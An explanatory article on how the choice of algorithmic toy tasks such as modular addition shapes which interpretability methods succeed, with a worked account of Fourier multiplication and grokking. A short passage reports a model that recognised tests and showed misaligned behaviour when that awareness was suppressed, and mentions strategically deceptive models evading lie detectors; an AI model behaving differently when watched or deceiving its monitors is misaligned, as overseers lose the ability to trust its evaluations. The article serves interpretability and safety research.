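# How the choice of algorithmic toy tasks shapes which interpretability methods succeed

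## What are algorithmic toy tasks, and when has an interpretability method succeeded on one?

An algorithmic toy task is a small task, with an exact and known rule for the correct output, that researchers train or build a neural network to perform so they can study the network. Examples include adding hours on a clock face (nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock), finding the largest number in a list, and checking that every bracket in a string has a partner. Although a programmer could solve any of these in a few lines of code, researchers train networks on them because a network that does something simple is easier to analyze.

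Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's internal numbers how it produces its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as knowledge of the mechanisms that lets a person predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. People most want to understand language models in this way, but many of the most complete explanations are of networks that do clock arithmetic or something like it. This makes it hard to tell whether a method succeeded because it is good or because clock arithmetic happens to suit it.

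### What a transformer computes

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in a toy task, single numbers or symbols. It looks up a vector for each token. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions:

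stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values using those weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream.

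The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes every entry of the result through a nonlinear function (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are the neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each possible output token.

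An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Because layers only add to the residual stream, we can write the final activation as a sum of contributions from individual attention heads and MLPs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this additive structure as central to mechanistic work on transformers.

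### The methods

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labeled activations to predict a chosen variable. For example, researchers can record the activations of a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and label the activations after each move by whether a certain square holds a black disc. If a linear classifier trained on this data can predict the label on new games, the activations contain that information. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses it.

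Researchers use ablation to find out which components a model relies on. They replace a component's output, for instance by overwriting one head's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs, and measure how much worse the model performs. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, warn that even an average may be a vector the model never produces, as when a component's activations lie around a circle and their mean lies at the centre. This problem can arise in clock arithmetic, since networks trained on it do arrange numbers in circles.

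Patching replaces part of a model's activations with those from another input to see how the output changes. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is". The analyst reruns the France prompt with one activation taken from the Italy run. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, it depended on that activation. Patching in the other direction, from France into Italy, tests whether the activation is enough to restore the answer Paris. Researchers usually measure the change in the difference between the Paris and Rome logits.

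Ordinary patching swaps a whole activation, which may carry several variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is trained to find a subspace of activations in which patching changes only one chosen variable. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and an analyst suspects that it starts by computing the sum of the first two. DAS takes pairs of inputs in which that sum differs and adjusts a rotation of the activation space until swapping in a few rotated coordinates from one input changes the other's answer to the new sum plus its original third number.

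A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. The textbook example is a circuit that continues repeated text. In the sequence A B C A B, one attention head writes each token's identity into the position after it. A later head uses that record to find the token that followed B last time, and raises the logit for C.

Superposition is a model's use of overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. For example, a model can represent three features in a plane by setting their directions 120 degrees apart. Reading along a feature's direction gives its full strength when it is the only one on, but half its strength when another equally strong feature is also on. Superposition therefore works tolerably well as long as few features are on at the same time.

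A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the form that Barez and colleagues take as standard, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the summed strengths of the directions in use. Given enough activations from the plane just described, a good SAE would find the three directions. Unlike a probe or a DAS run, an SAE doesn't need a list of variables to look for.

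### The tasks

The most studied task is modular addition, which is clock arithmetic with any number of hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to read two numbers below 113 and output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Modular addition is a special case of group multiplication. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members to give a member of the set, and every member has an inverse. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the work to groups such as S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

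*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. *AlgZoo*, a collection of models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains networks with as few as 8 parameters and at most 1,408. The family ARC has studied longest consists of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and update a single hidden vector. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes how attention heads in a sorting model come to divide the range of numbers between them, or to make small corrections to one another.

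Other tasks require a model to track a state that changes over a sequence. In some, the model simulates an automaton, which has a finite set of states and a fixed table that gives the next state for each incoming symbol. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports experiments with shallow transformers on 19 automata. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies a single task, tracking the order of objects through a series of swaps. Its experiments include pretrained language models fine-tuned on this task, so toy tasks can also be used to study models that are not toys.

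The last two rows of the table involve no ordinary training on a task. Software creates compiled models by translating a short program directly into transformer weights. A researcher creates synthetic feature vectors by picking a set of directions and adding up a few chosen at random. These sums are used in place of a model's activations.

| Task | Input and output | Typical model size | What researchers know exactly | Methods mostly used |
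|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition and group multiplication | Two elements in; their sum or product out | One layer; width 128 and 512 neurons for Nanda and colleagues | The rule, the inputs, the answer | Fourier analysis, reading weights, ablation |
| Maximum and second-largest position | A list of numbers in; the largest value or a position out | One head of width 32 for Gross and colleagues; 10 to 432 parameters in the cases ARC works through | The rule, every comparison between numbers, the distribution of inputs | Reading weights, bounds on accuracy, estimates of accuracy |
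| Sorting | An unordered list in; the ordered list out | A small transformer, for instance with two heads | The rule, the correct next item at each step | Attention patterns, comparison of training stages |
| Bracket matching | A string of brackets in; balanced or unbalanced out | A few layers | The rule, the nesting depth at each position | Attention patterns, ablation, patching |
| Othello and chess move prediction | The moves so far in; a next move out | Eight layers for the best-known Othello model | The rules, the contents of every square after every move | Linear probes, edits to activations, SAEs |
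| Automata and permutation tracking | Symbols or swaps in; the resulting state out | From shallow transformers to pretrained language models | The rule, the state after each step | Linear probes, patching |
| Models compiled from programs | Whatever the program takes and returns | As many layers as the program needs, usually few | The rule, the variables and the mechanism | Circuit finding, patching |
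| Synthetic feature vectors | A sum of a few chosen directions in; the same vector, rebuilt, out | Often no model besides the SAE itself | The directions and their strengths | SAEs |

### Rule, variables and mechanism

People often say that toy tasks come with ground truth, meaning something known for certain that an interpretation can be checked against. This ground truth covers the task's rule and variables, but not the mechanism, which is whatever the trained network does to get from input to output. In modular addition, the rule is that the output equals (a + b) mod 113. The variables are quantities anyone can compute for any input, such as a, b, their plain sum, and whether that sum reaches 113. Neither the rule nor the variables reveal the mechanism. A person would probably add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large, but the network that Nanda and colleagues studied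 used sines and cosines.

With a trained toy model, we know the rule and the variables in advance, but not how the network computes its answer. Three studies of group multiplication, for example, agreed on the task but differed in their accounts of how networks solve it. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks trained on S5 represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the same set-up and concluded instead that the neurons sort reorderings into cosets, which are blocks whose members share some property, such as which object ends up in first place. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then found structure in the weights that both earlier teams had overlooked.

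One difficulty is that models can learn different mechanisms for the same task. Li and colleagues found that language models learn one of two procedures for tracking swaps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led to a qualitatively different mechanism for modular addition.

A single network may also have several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions (true-or-false inputs, true-or-false output) and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several algorithms that passed the causal tests for matching the same network. A single algorithm could also match different subspaces of the network. The tests in common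 use may be too weak, or these networks may have no single correct description. Either way, researchers cannot simply look up a trained toy model's mechanism and grade a method against it. Compiled models at least partly avoid this problem because the compiler's user knows which component does what.

### Three standards of success

Papers on toy tasks report success in quite different senses. Three standards cover most of them.

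The weakest standard of success is recovering a known variable. A probe meets it by correctly predicting the contents of an Othello square from the model's activations on games the probe has not seen. An SAE meets it if one of its directions is active exactly when a known variable takes a certain value. Testing this requires knowing only the task's rule and variables, so any trained toy model will do. The standard is weak because, as noted for probes, an activation can contain information that doesn't affect the output.

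A more demanding standard requires the researcher to predict how an intervention, such as an ablation or a patch, will change the output, and then check. When Nanda and colleagues removed the frequencies that their explanation relied on, accuracy fell to chance, while removing the rest slightly improved performance. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit carries activations from a corrupted input. They add that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour. However, the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found in their small networks also passed tests of this type.

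The strictest standard is to account for the model's accuracy from its weights. Gross and colleagues require a program that takes in the weights and returns a number b guaranteed not to exceed the true accuracy s. A program can do this trivially by returning zero, which is always valid but uninformative, or by running the model on every possible input, which gives b = s but takes the most computation and no understanding of the model. An explanation of the model is useful if it lets the program bring b/s close to one with much less computation than the exhaustive check. The program must calculate b as if anything the explanation leaves out reduced accuracy as much as possible.

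Wu and colleagues add the condition that the bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so a wrong explanation can weaken the bound but can't inflate it. They applied the test to the dispute over group multiplication and could get no useful bound from either of the earlier explanations on its own. Yet Chughtai and colleagues had supported theirs with ablations, and Stander and colleagues theirs with a series of causal experiments. An explanation can evidently do well on interventions and still leave most of the model's accuracy unexplained.

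ARC relaxes the guarantee and asks for an estimate of the model's accuracy derived from its structure rather than from sample runs. One way to grade the estimate is to compare its mean squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of compute. The other is surprise accounting, which counts in bits how much luck an explanation assumes. Checking the sign of one weight adds one bit, and any surprise the explanation leaves in the model's accuracy is added to the total. ARC considers a model fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. The largest network ARC claims to more or less understand by that measure has 32 parameters.

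Not every method can meet all of these standards, and meeting one does not guarantee meeting another. A linear probe cannot bound a model's accuracy, for example, and an accuracy bound does not show whether an SAE would have found the right directions. When a paper reports that a method works on a toy task, readers first need to check which standard it used.

### How the tasks differ from natural text

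Five properties set most of these tasks apart from the text on which language models train.

1. A computer can run through every input. Modular addition with 113 numbers has 12,769 input pairs, S5 has 14,400, and lists of four numbers below 64 come to about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues stopped at four numbers because a fifth would have put the exhaustive check out of reach. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which already allows more than six billion billion prompts of four tokens.
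2. The model does one thing. Every weight in a modular-addition network either serves modular addition or serves nothing, so an analyst can treat the unexplained remainder as noise. In a language model the same neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and ablating it disturbs all of them.
3. The variables are few, and a person can list them. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible contents each. Nobody has a list of the variables behind ordinary prose, and Barez and colleagues point out that some of a model's concepts may have no natural human description.
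4. The tasks have symmetry. Add one to an input of modular addition and the answer moves by one, wherever on the clock the numbers started. Reordering a list leaves its maximum unchanged. An analyst who understands one case can often extend the explanation to all the others by symmetry, and the proofs of Wu and colleagues exploit exactly this. No such rule connects the capital of France with the capital of Italy.
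5. There is no long tail of rare cases. Researchers usually draw toy inputs uniformly, so an explanation that covers most inputs covers most of what the model does. Natural text has a small stock of very common patterns and an enormous stock of rare ones, like surnames that occur twice in a corpus.

Not every task has all five. Othello has too many possible games to list, and ARC's networks take real numbers as input, and these cannot all be listed. In both cases, researchers can still generate as many inputs as they need, each with its correct answer. Toy tasks can also have rare cases, but these are easy to count. Gross and colleagues found that their models do not reliably copy the smallest numbers, and calculated that this matters for roughly one list in eight thousand.

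### Two kinds of transfer

A result from a toy task can carry over to language models in two ways that are easy to confuse. In mechanism transfer, an algorithm or representation found in a toy model also exists in a language model. In method transfer, an interpretability method that succeeded on toy models also succeeds on language models.

Universality is the idea that different models learn similar mechanisms. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which they share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. Their own networks supported only the weak form, because which representations a network learned varied with the random seed. Barez and colleagues similarly describe much of the evidence for strong universality in the wider literature as fragile. If universality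 fails, Chughtai and colleagues advise the field to turn to scalable and more automated techniques that work directly on the models people care about, which assumes that methods can generalize across models even when mechanisms don't.

A mechanism can carry over from a toy model to a language model when the method that found it does not, and the reverse can also happen. A language model might arrange numbers in a circle, as a modular-addition network does, but the analysis that revealed the circle in the small network needs a complete table of inputs, which nobody could compile for the language model. In the reverse case, patching might work perfectly well on a language model that adds in a way no toy model has.

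The two claims also require different evidence. A researcher tests mechanism transfer by looking for the circle inside a language model. Testing method transfer requires a language model for which the right answer is available from some other source, and people turned to toy tasks in large part because such models are scarce.

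## Why do researchers choose these tasks, and what do critics object to?

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, argued for toy tasks in 2022 in a long list of open problems for people entering the field. He called work on them interpretability "on easy mode". The network is tiny and performs a single task, and the researcher knows the data and the best possible solution exactly.

Nanda's main reason for working on easy mode is that a toy model can help to explain something puzzling about neural networks in general. He recommends four steps:

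1. Simplify to the smallest setting that still shows the puzzling behaviour.
2. Reverse-engineer the resulting model in as much detail as possible.
3. Extrapolate, by deciding which findings ought to hold elsewhere and, if possible, turning them into automated tests.
4. Verify those findings on other models, such as larger ones, ones trained on different tasks, or the same model with a different random seed.

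His own example is grokking. Small networks trained on modular addition first memorise the training examples and fail on new ones, and then, after much more training, fairly suddenly start getting the new ones right. Nanda simplified the set-up to a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation or bias terms, two standard parts, and worked out its algorithm from the weights. He could then see the algorithm forming gradually while performance on new examples still looked flat. The memorised answers added so much noise that the progress didn't show until later training removed those answers. Nanda hoped that findings like this about how networks learn would generalise, though he guessed that the Fourier analysis behind this one would not.

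Nanda said in an interview that people who plan research around toy models often never check whether their findings hold in real language models, which he called a crucial mistake. One of his open problems starts from the language model instead. Given a sentence like "John and Mary went shopping, and John handed some milk to", GPT-2 Small fills in "Mary". Researchers had already traced its behaviour on this task, called indirect object identification, to a circuit of about 25 attention heads. Nanda suggested training a tiny model on a bare version of the task (John, Mary, John, then Mary) to see whether it learns the same algorithm.

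He also recommended toy tasks for testing the tools themselves. Causal scrubbing, for instance, tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before. Such a test is much easier to judge on a network that someone already understands, which requires more than knowing the task's rule. *Which Circuit is it?*, a series of toy-model experiments, adds that an analyst can sometimes list every possible subcircuit in a small enough network.

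Toy tasks also make good exercises for beginners. In *Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges*, Alejandro Acelas offers three transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and a website that scores solutions automatically, because most other ways of practising give learners no feedback on whether they have discovered anything.

Nanda wrote that algorithmic tasks excited him less than some of the other problems on his list. His practical tips leave researchers a lot of freedom. He advises using as few layers as possible, trying many variations of the set-up, and choosing a problem that is neither too simple to be interesting nor too complex to be tractable. This is sensible advice for finishing a project, but it means that people tend to study networks they expect to be able to explain.

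### How the choice of tasks could mislead a field

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made task selection a central complaint in a series of posts in early 2023. He objected that a group of well-known papers on circuits and features, including the modular-addition study, neither explained how their tasks were selected nor argued that the tasks mattered for AI safety. Some of the results could therefore amount to p-hacking, where a researcher runs many analyses and reports whichever comes out well.

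Readers can get a misleading picture of a field even if every paper in it is correct. Casper did not think the results were false, and praised the modular-addition study as thorough enough to leave little doubt about how the network worked.

Suppose researchers could train a network on any of 100 tasks (the numbers here are invented). The network learns a clean algorithm on 20 of them and a messy set of special cases on the other 80. Method A is designed to find clean algorithms. Method B is cruder but works equally well on both kinds of network.

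| Invented example | Successes on 20 clean tasks | Successes on 80 messy tasks | Successes on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Method B | 10 | 40 | 50 |

If researchers study only the clean tasks, they will report that A succeeds 90 percent of the time and B 50 percent. Both results are true and would replicate. But over all 100 tasks, A succeeds 22 percent of the time and B still succeeds 50 percent, so someone who relies on the published results to choose a method for a new task will probably choose the worse one.

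Selective publication can also mislead readers about the mechanisms networks learn. Suppose researchers try A on all 100 tasks and publish only the successes. Readers then see 22 papers, 18 of which describe a clean algorithm. They may well conclude that networks usually learn clean algorithms, although only a fifth of the networks in this example do. Repeating the published experiments with new random seeds wouldn't reveal either mistake, because the other tasks would still be missing.

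Casper showed only that readers couldn't rule out something like this, not that it had happened. How much it matters also depends on what the reader wants. Someone who wants to understand grokking can study whichever task shows it most clearly, but anyone deciding which method to use on a language model needs to know how the tasks were chosen.

### Easy guesses and hand analysis

Casper also objected that toy tasks have trivial solutions, which gives the analyst an unrealistic advantage. A person who knows the rule for matching brackets can guess that the network keeps a count of open brackets, and then look for it. Casper thinks coming up with the hypothesis is the hard part of interpretability, and that it resembles getting a computer to write a program from examples of what the program should do. People use neural networks for problems whose solutions nobody can write down, so Casper expects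 that dangerous failures in advanced systems won't come from mechanisms this easy to guess.

A commenter replied that in many sciences, solving toy problems has led to theories that help with real ones. Casper agreed that this had happened but doubted that it applied here, because toy interpretability problems are easier in the same way that real ones are hard. Casper compared working on them to people writing and studying simple search algorithms as a step towards automatic programming. Casper also argued that toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering tools, and saw no clear trend towards them after six years of research on circuits.

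Casper overstates the case in one respect, because researchers can know what a network computes without knowing how. Nanda knew the rule for modular addition but did not expect the network to use Fourier transforms, and three teams who knew the rules of group multiplication disagreed about the mechanism. Still, these analysts could use well-developed mathematics, which nobody has for the novels and news articles in a language model's training data.

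Critics also object that experts did most of this work by hand, which will not scale to large models. Casper argued that safety researchers working on mechanistic interpretability should prioritise only the automatic generation of hypotheses. One commenter thought this was too strict, since human judgement is so useful, and proposed that the human labour required should grow far more slowly than the network, or not at all. The commenter's standard seems fairer, but reading a one-layer network's weights by hand doesn't meet it either.

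### Toy models or real ones

Casper's broadest objection was that researchers had not used their tools on problems engineers have, such as finding a hidden fault in a deployed system. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Casper argued that applications and benchmarks show much more clearly than exploration does whether the field is making progress.

Casper's posts describe exploratory work and experiments with toy models as valuable and worth continuing. But Casper objected that such work made up most of the field, and argued that researchers should say when their work is exploratory and explain how it could plausibly lead to something practical.

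Others defended toy problems as a way to filter methods. People without much money or computing power can work on them, researchers can study one difficulty at a time, and anyone can discard the methods that later fail to scale. This argument is good as long as someone later tests the methods at scale, but it is weaker if researchers drop methods because they do badly on toy tasks. In the invented example, B succeeds on only half of the clean tasks, so a researcher who filtered methods that way would discard B, the better method.

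Researchers may also not learn more from studying a real language model. These models are too large to study whole, so people often study them on one narrow kind of prompt, like the sentences about John and Mary. In a discussion under the post *One layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, an employee of the research organisation Redwood Research questioned whether this was much better than training a small model on the same prompts. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic replied that he might prefer the small model.

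Olah's reason was superposition. Parts of a language model that seem dedicated to one task may do other things on other text, and an analyst who looks only at a narrow set of prompts will miss this. In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and he began to form a promising explanation. It failed when he went back to the full range of training text, where the components he thought he understood were often mainly doing something else. Olah described this as a very casual investigation, so it is more an anecdote than a result.

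An analyst can examine everything a toy model was trained to do. Olah conceded that such a model largely avoids superposition, and that its features may not resemble those of a larger model. His argument is a reason to trust researchers' claims about toy models, but not to expect the same in language models.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges

One way to deal with biased selection is to have someone other than the analyst choose the task. In February 2023 Casper published two networks without revealing the rules behind their labels, and asked others to recover each rule and explain the mechanism. Casper and Nanda offered $1,500 in charitable donations as prizes.

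In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper reports that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges within a few months, sooner than Casper had expected. The first network was a small image classifier for handwritten digits. Casper had secretly chosen one image and labelled every other image 1 if it was very close to or very far from that image, and 0 if it was in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had learned detectors for the chosen image and "anti-detectors" for its opposite, and supported this with causal scrubbing. Casper called it a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. The test was imperfect because Casper had given out the secret image as a hint, and one person used it to work out the rule without looking inside the network.

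The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers, x and y, and output 0 or 1. Casper built it largely from Nanda's modular-addition code and used almost the same range of numbers, but he deliberately made the labelling rule awkward. The rule added and subtracted points according to tests such as whether x² was less than 200 times the square root of y, included a term based on the remainder when x^1.5, rounded down, is divided by 8, and set the label by whether the total was below zero. After training on half of the pairs, the network labelled about 97 percent of the others correctly.

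In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explain how this network assigns its labels but argue that recovering the rule from it is infeasible, because the network never learned the rule. Almost all the processing happened in the embeddings (the vectors the network looks up for each number), and the network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby pairs. Casper accepted this as a solution, with a caveat.

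Analysts found a compact algorithm in one of two networks with similar architectures and inputs, and something like a smoothed map of the training data in the other. This is good evidence that the choice of rule matters. Casper concluded, much more broadly, that people should expect very limited progress in thoroughly explaining non-toy models on tasks nobody has cherry-picked. Two networks are too few to support that, especially since one had a coherent solution and Casper designed the other's rule to be irregular. Casper also described both challenges as completely toy and wanted later ones not to be.

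*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, deliberately combines two extensively studied tasks (indirect object identification and arithmetic) with two that had not been studied extensively (multiple-choice question answering and a set of school science questions). The paper warns that if everyone works on the same tasks, methods may improve only on those tasks.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

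By 2025 Nanda had moved closer to Casper's position. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead. In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. They credited Casper, among others, with making many of the same points earlier.

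The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for a larger safety goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests but had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 percent of the time. They didn't need a full explanation of how the model works to do this.

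The DeepMind team leaves toy models, and even small language models such as GPT-2 Small, off its list of settings that are likely to be useful under any theory of how to make AI safe. It worries that researchers will study quirks that don't generalise. The team thinks toy projects can still be great, but that they need a more convincing goal and proxy task than other projects. It also expects that most insights about today's models won't be directly useful for future ones, and that the lasting value will mostly come from learning which methods work. If so, it matters more whether methods carry over to other models than whether mechanisms do.

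Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning as models change, whereas people who know why a fix works can tell when it is about to fail. He also argues that ambitious work has ways to measure progress. The explanation of indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and their circuits pass a slightly stricter test.

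However, they get these circuits from models they train from scratch to have few connections. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder, but guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. Casper worried about people choosing tasks to suit their methods, and these researchers build the model to suit the method, though they do so openly. Gao plans to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and use what people learn from it to do the same for GPT-2. One commenter wanted to start even smaller, with one-layer toy models, and add layers only after fully understanding the smaller ones. ARC released AlgZoo in response to this debate, as a set of test cases for any ambitious approach.

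Another commenter thought that full understanding was unattainable at any pace, because a language model contains more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Even approximate explanations are difficult when other components compensate for the one an analyst has removed. A critic of the pragmatic approach argued that the most important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted their uses. The DeepMind team concedes that this might be true and says some of the field should work that way, but thinks too many researchers already do because they enjoy it.

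In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) asks for deeper theoretical work and for analysis of problems that matter, not only toy problems meant to show how a method works. The 2026 position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes judging research by what its explanations enable people to do as well as by how well they explain.

Judging research by its usefulness can also bias which work gets selected. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, objects that if interpretability has to beat methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever beat those methods, whether or not it produced understanding. The DeepMind team warns of a similar problem with its own proxy tasks. A lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark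 of such lies but miss a model that deceives strategically.

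## Why does modular addition reward Fourier analysis?

The numbers in modular addition run from 0 to p − 1 and then wrap around to 0, so it is natural to place them on a circle, where a sine and a cosine give each number's position. Fourier analysis rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of sines and cosines of different frequencies. Applying it to the weights of networks trained on modular addition leaves a few large entries and almost nothing else, although there is no general reason why it should make a network's weights easier to read.

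### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues used p = 113. Their transformer takes the numbers a and b and an equals sign as input, and gives its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30 percent of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step.

After about 10,000 passes through the training data, the network's accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking. The training data had not changed, so the network must have found another way to compute its answers.

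### The algorithm

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned an algorithm they call Fourier multiplication. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p.

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Each number is now a point on a circle, at the angle wa or wb.
2. The attention and MLP layers compute the point at the sum of the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
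3. The output weights compare that point with every possible answer c, using cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results:

score of c = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The formula leaves out that the trained network weights some frequencies more than others. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, and for the correct c this happens at every frequency. The network needs no separate step for sums that pass p, because an extra turn around the circle doesn't change the cosine.

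Step 2 is hard because cos(wa) and cos(wb) both depend on the input, and a linear layer cannot multiply them. In step 3, cos(wc) is a constant for each answer, so the network can store it as a weight. For step 2, the network needs a nonlinear operation such as squaring, which works because (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² contains the product xy.

### A worked example

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1.

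| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score only 0.38 less. At k = 2, each step from one number to the next covers twice the angle, so the neighbours score much lower, and adding this frequency increases the margin over the best wrong answer to 1.60. Adding k = 3, the only other distinct frequency for p = 7, brings every wrong answer to −0.5 and the right one to 3.

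Larger moduli make these near misses worse, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes. With p = 113, any single frequency leaves a margin of about 0.0015. However, the network does not need all 56 frequencies to get a comfortable margin. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proves that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, the bound implies that five frequencies picked at random give a margin above 0.5 with at least 87 percent probability.

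### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A sixth was visible in the embedding, but later parts of the network hardly used it. The matrix that converts neurons into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the neurons' activations closely matched multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), as step 2 requires. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were well described by products and sums of waves at a single frequency.

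They then tested the explanation by deleting parts of the network or replacing them with what the algorithm predicts. The loss measures how little probability the network gives to correct answers, so lower is better. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their wave formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
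| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

These tests are unusually convincing because the formula for the logits, with only five fitted coefficients, replaces more than 1.4 million logits (113 answers for each of 12,769 pairs) and does better than the network itself. The tests provide less evidence about how the network carries out the multiplication in step 2, the step that later researchers disputed.

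### Progress measures

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to track the algorithm through training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only those five frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies. A memorised answer spreads over many frequencies and mostly survives the removal, so excluded loss rises when the network stops relying on memorisation.

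Training fell into three phases:

- For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised, and the five frequencies played no part.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although ordinary training and test loss barely moved. The network was building the general algorithm alongside its memorised answers.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and test loss suddenly dropped.

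The general algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some other regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions), these networks did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

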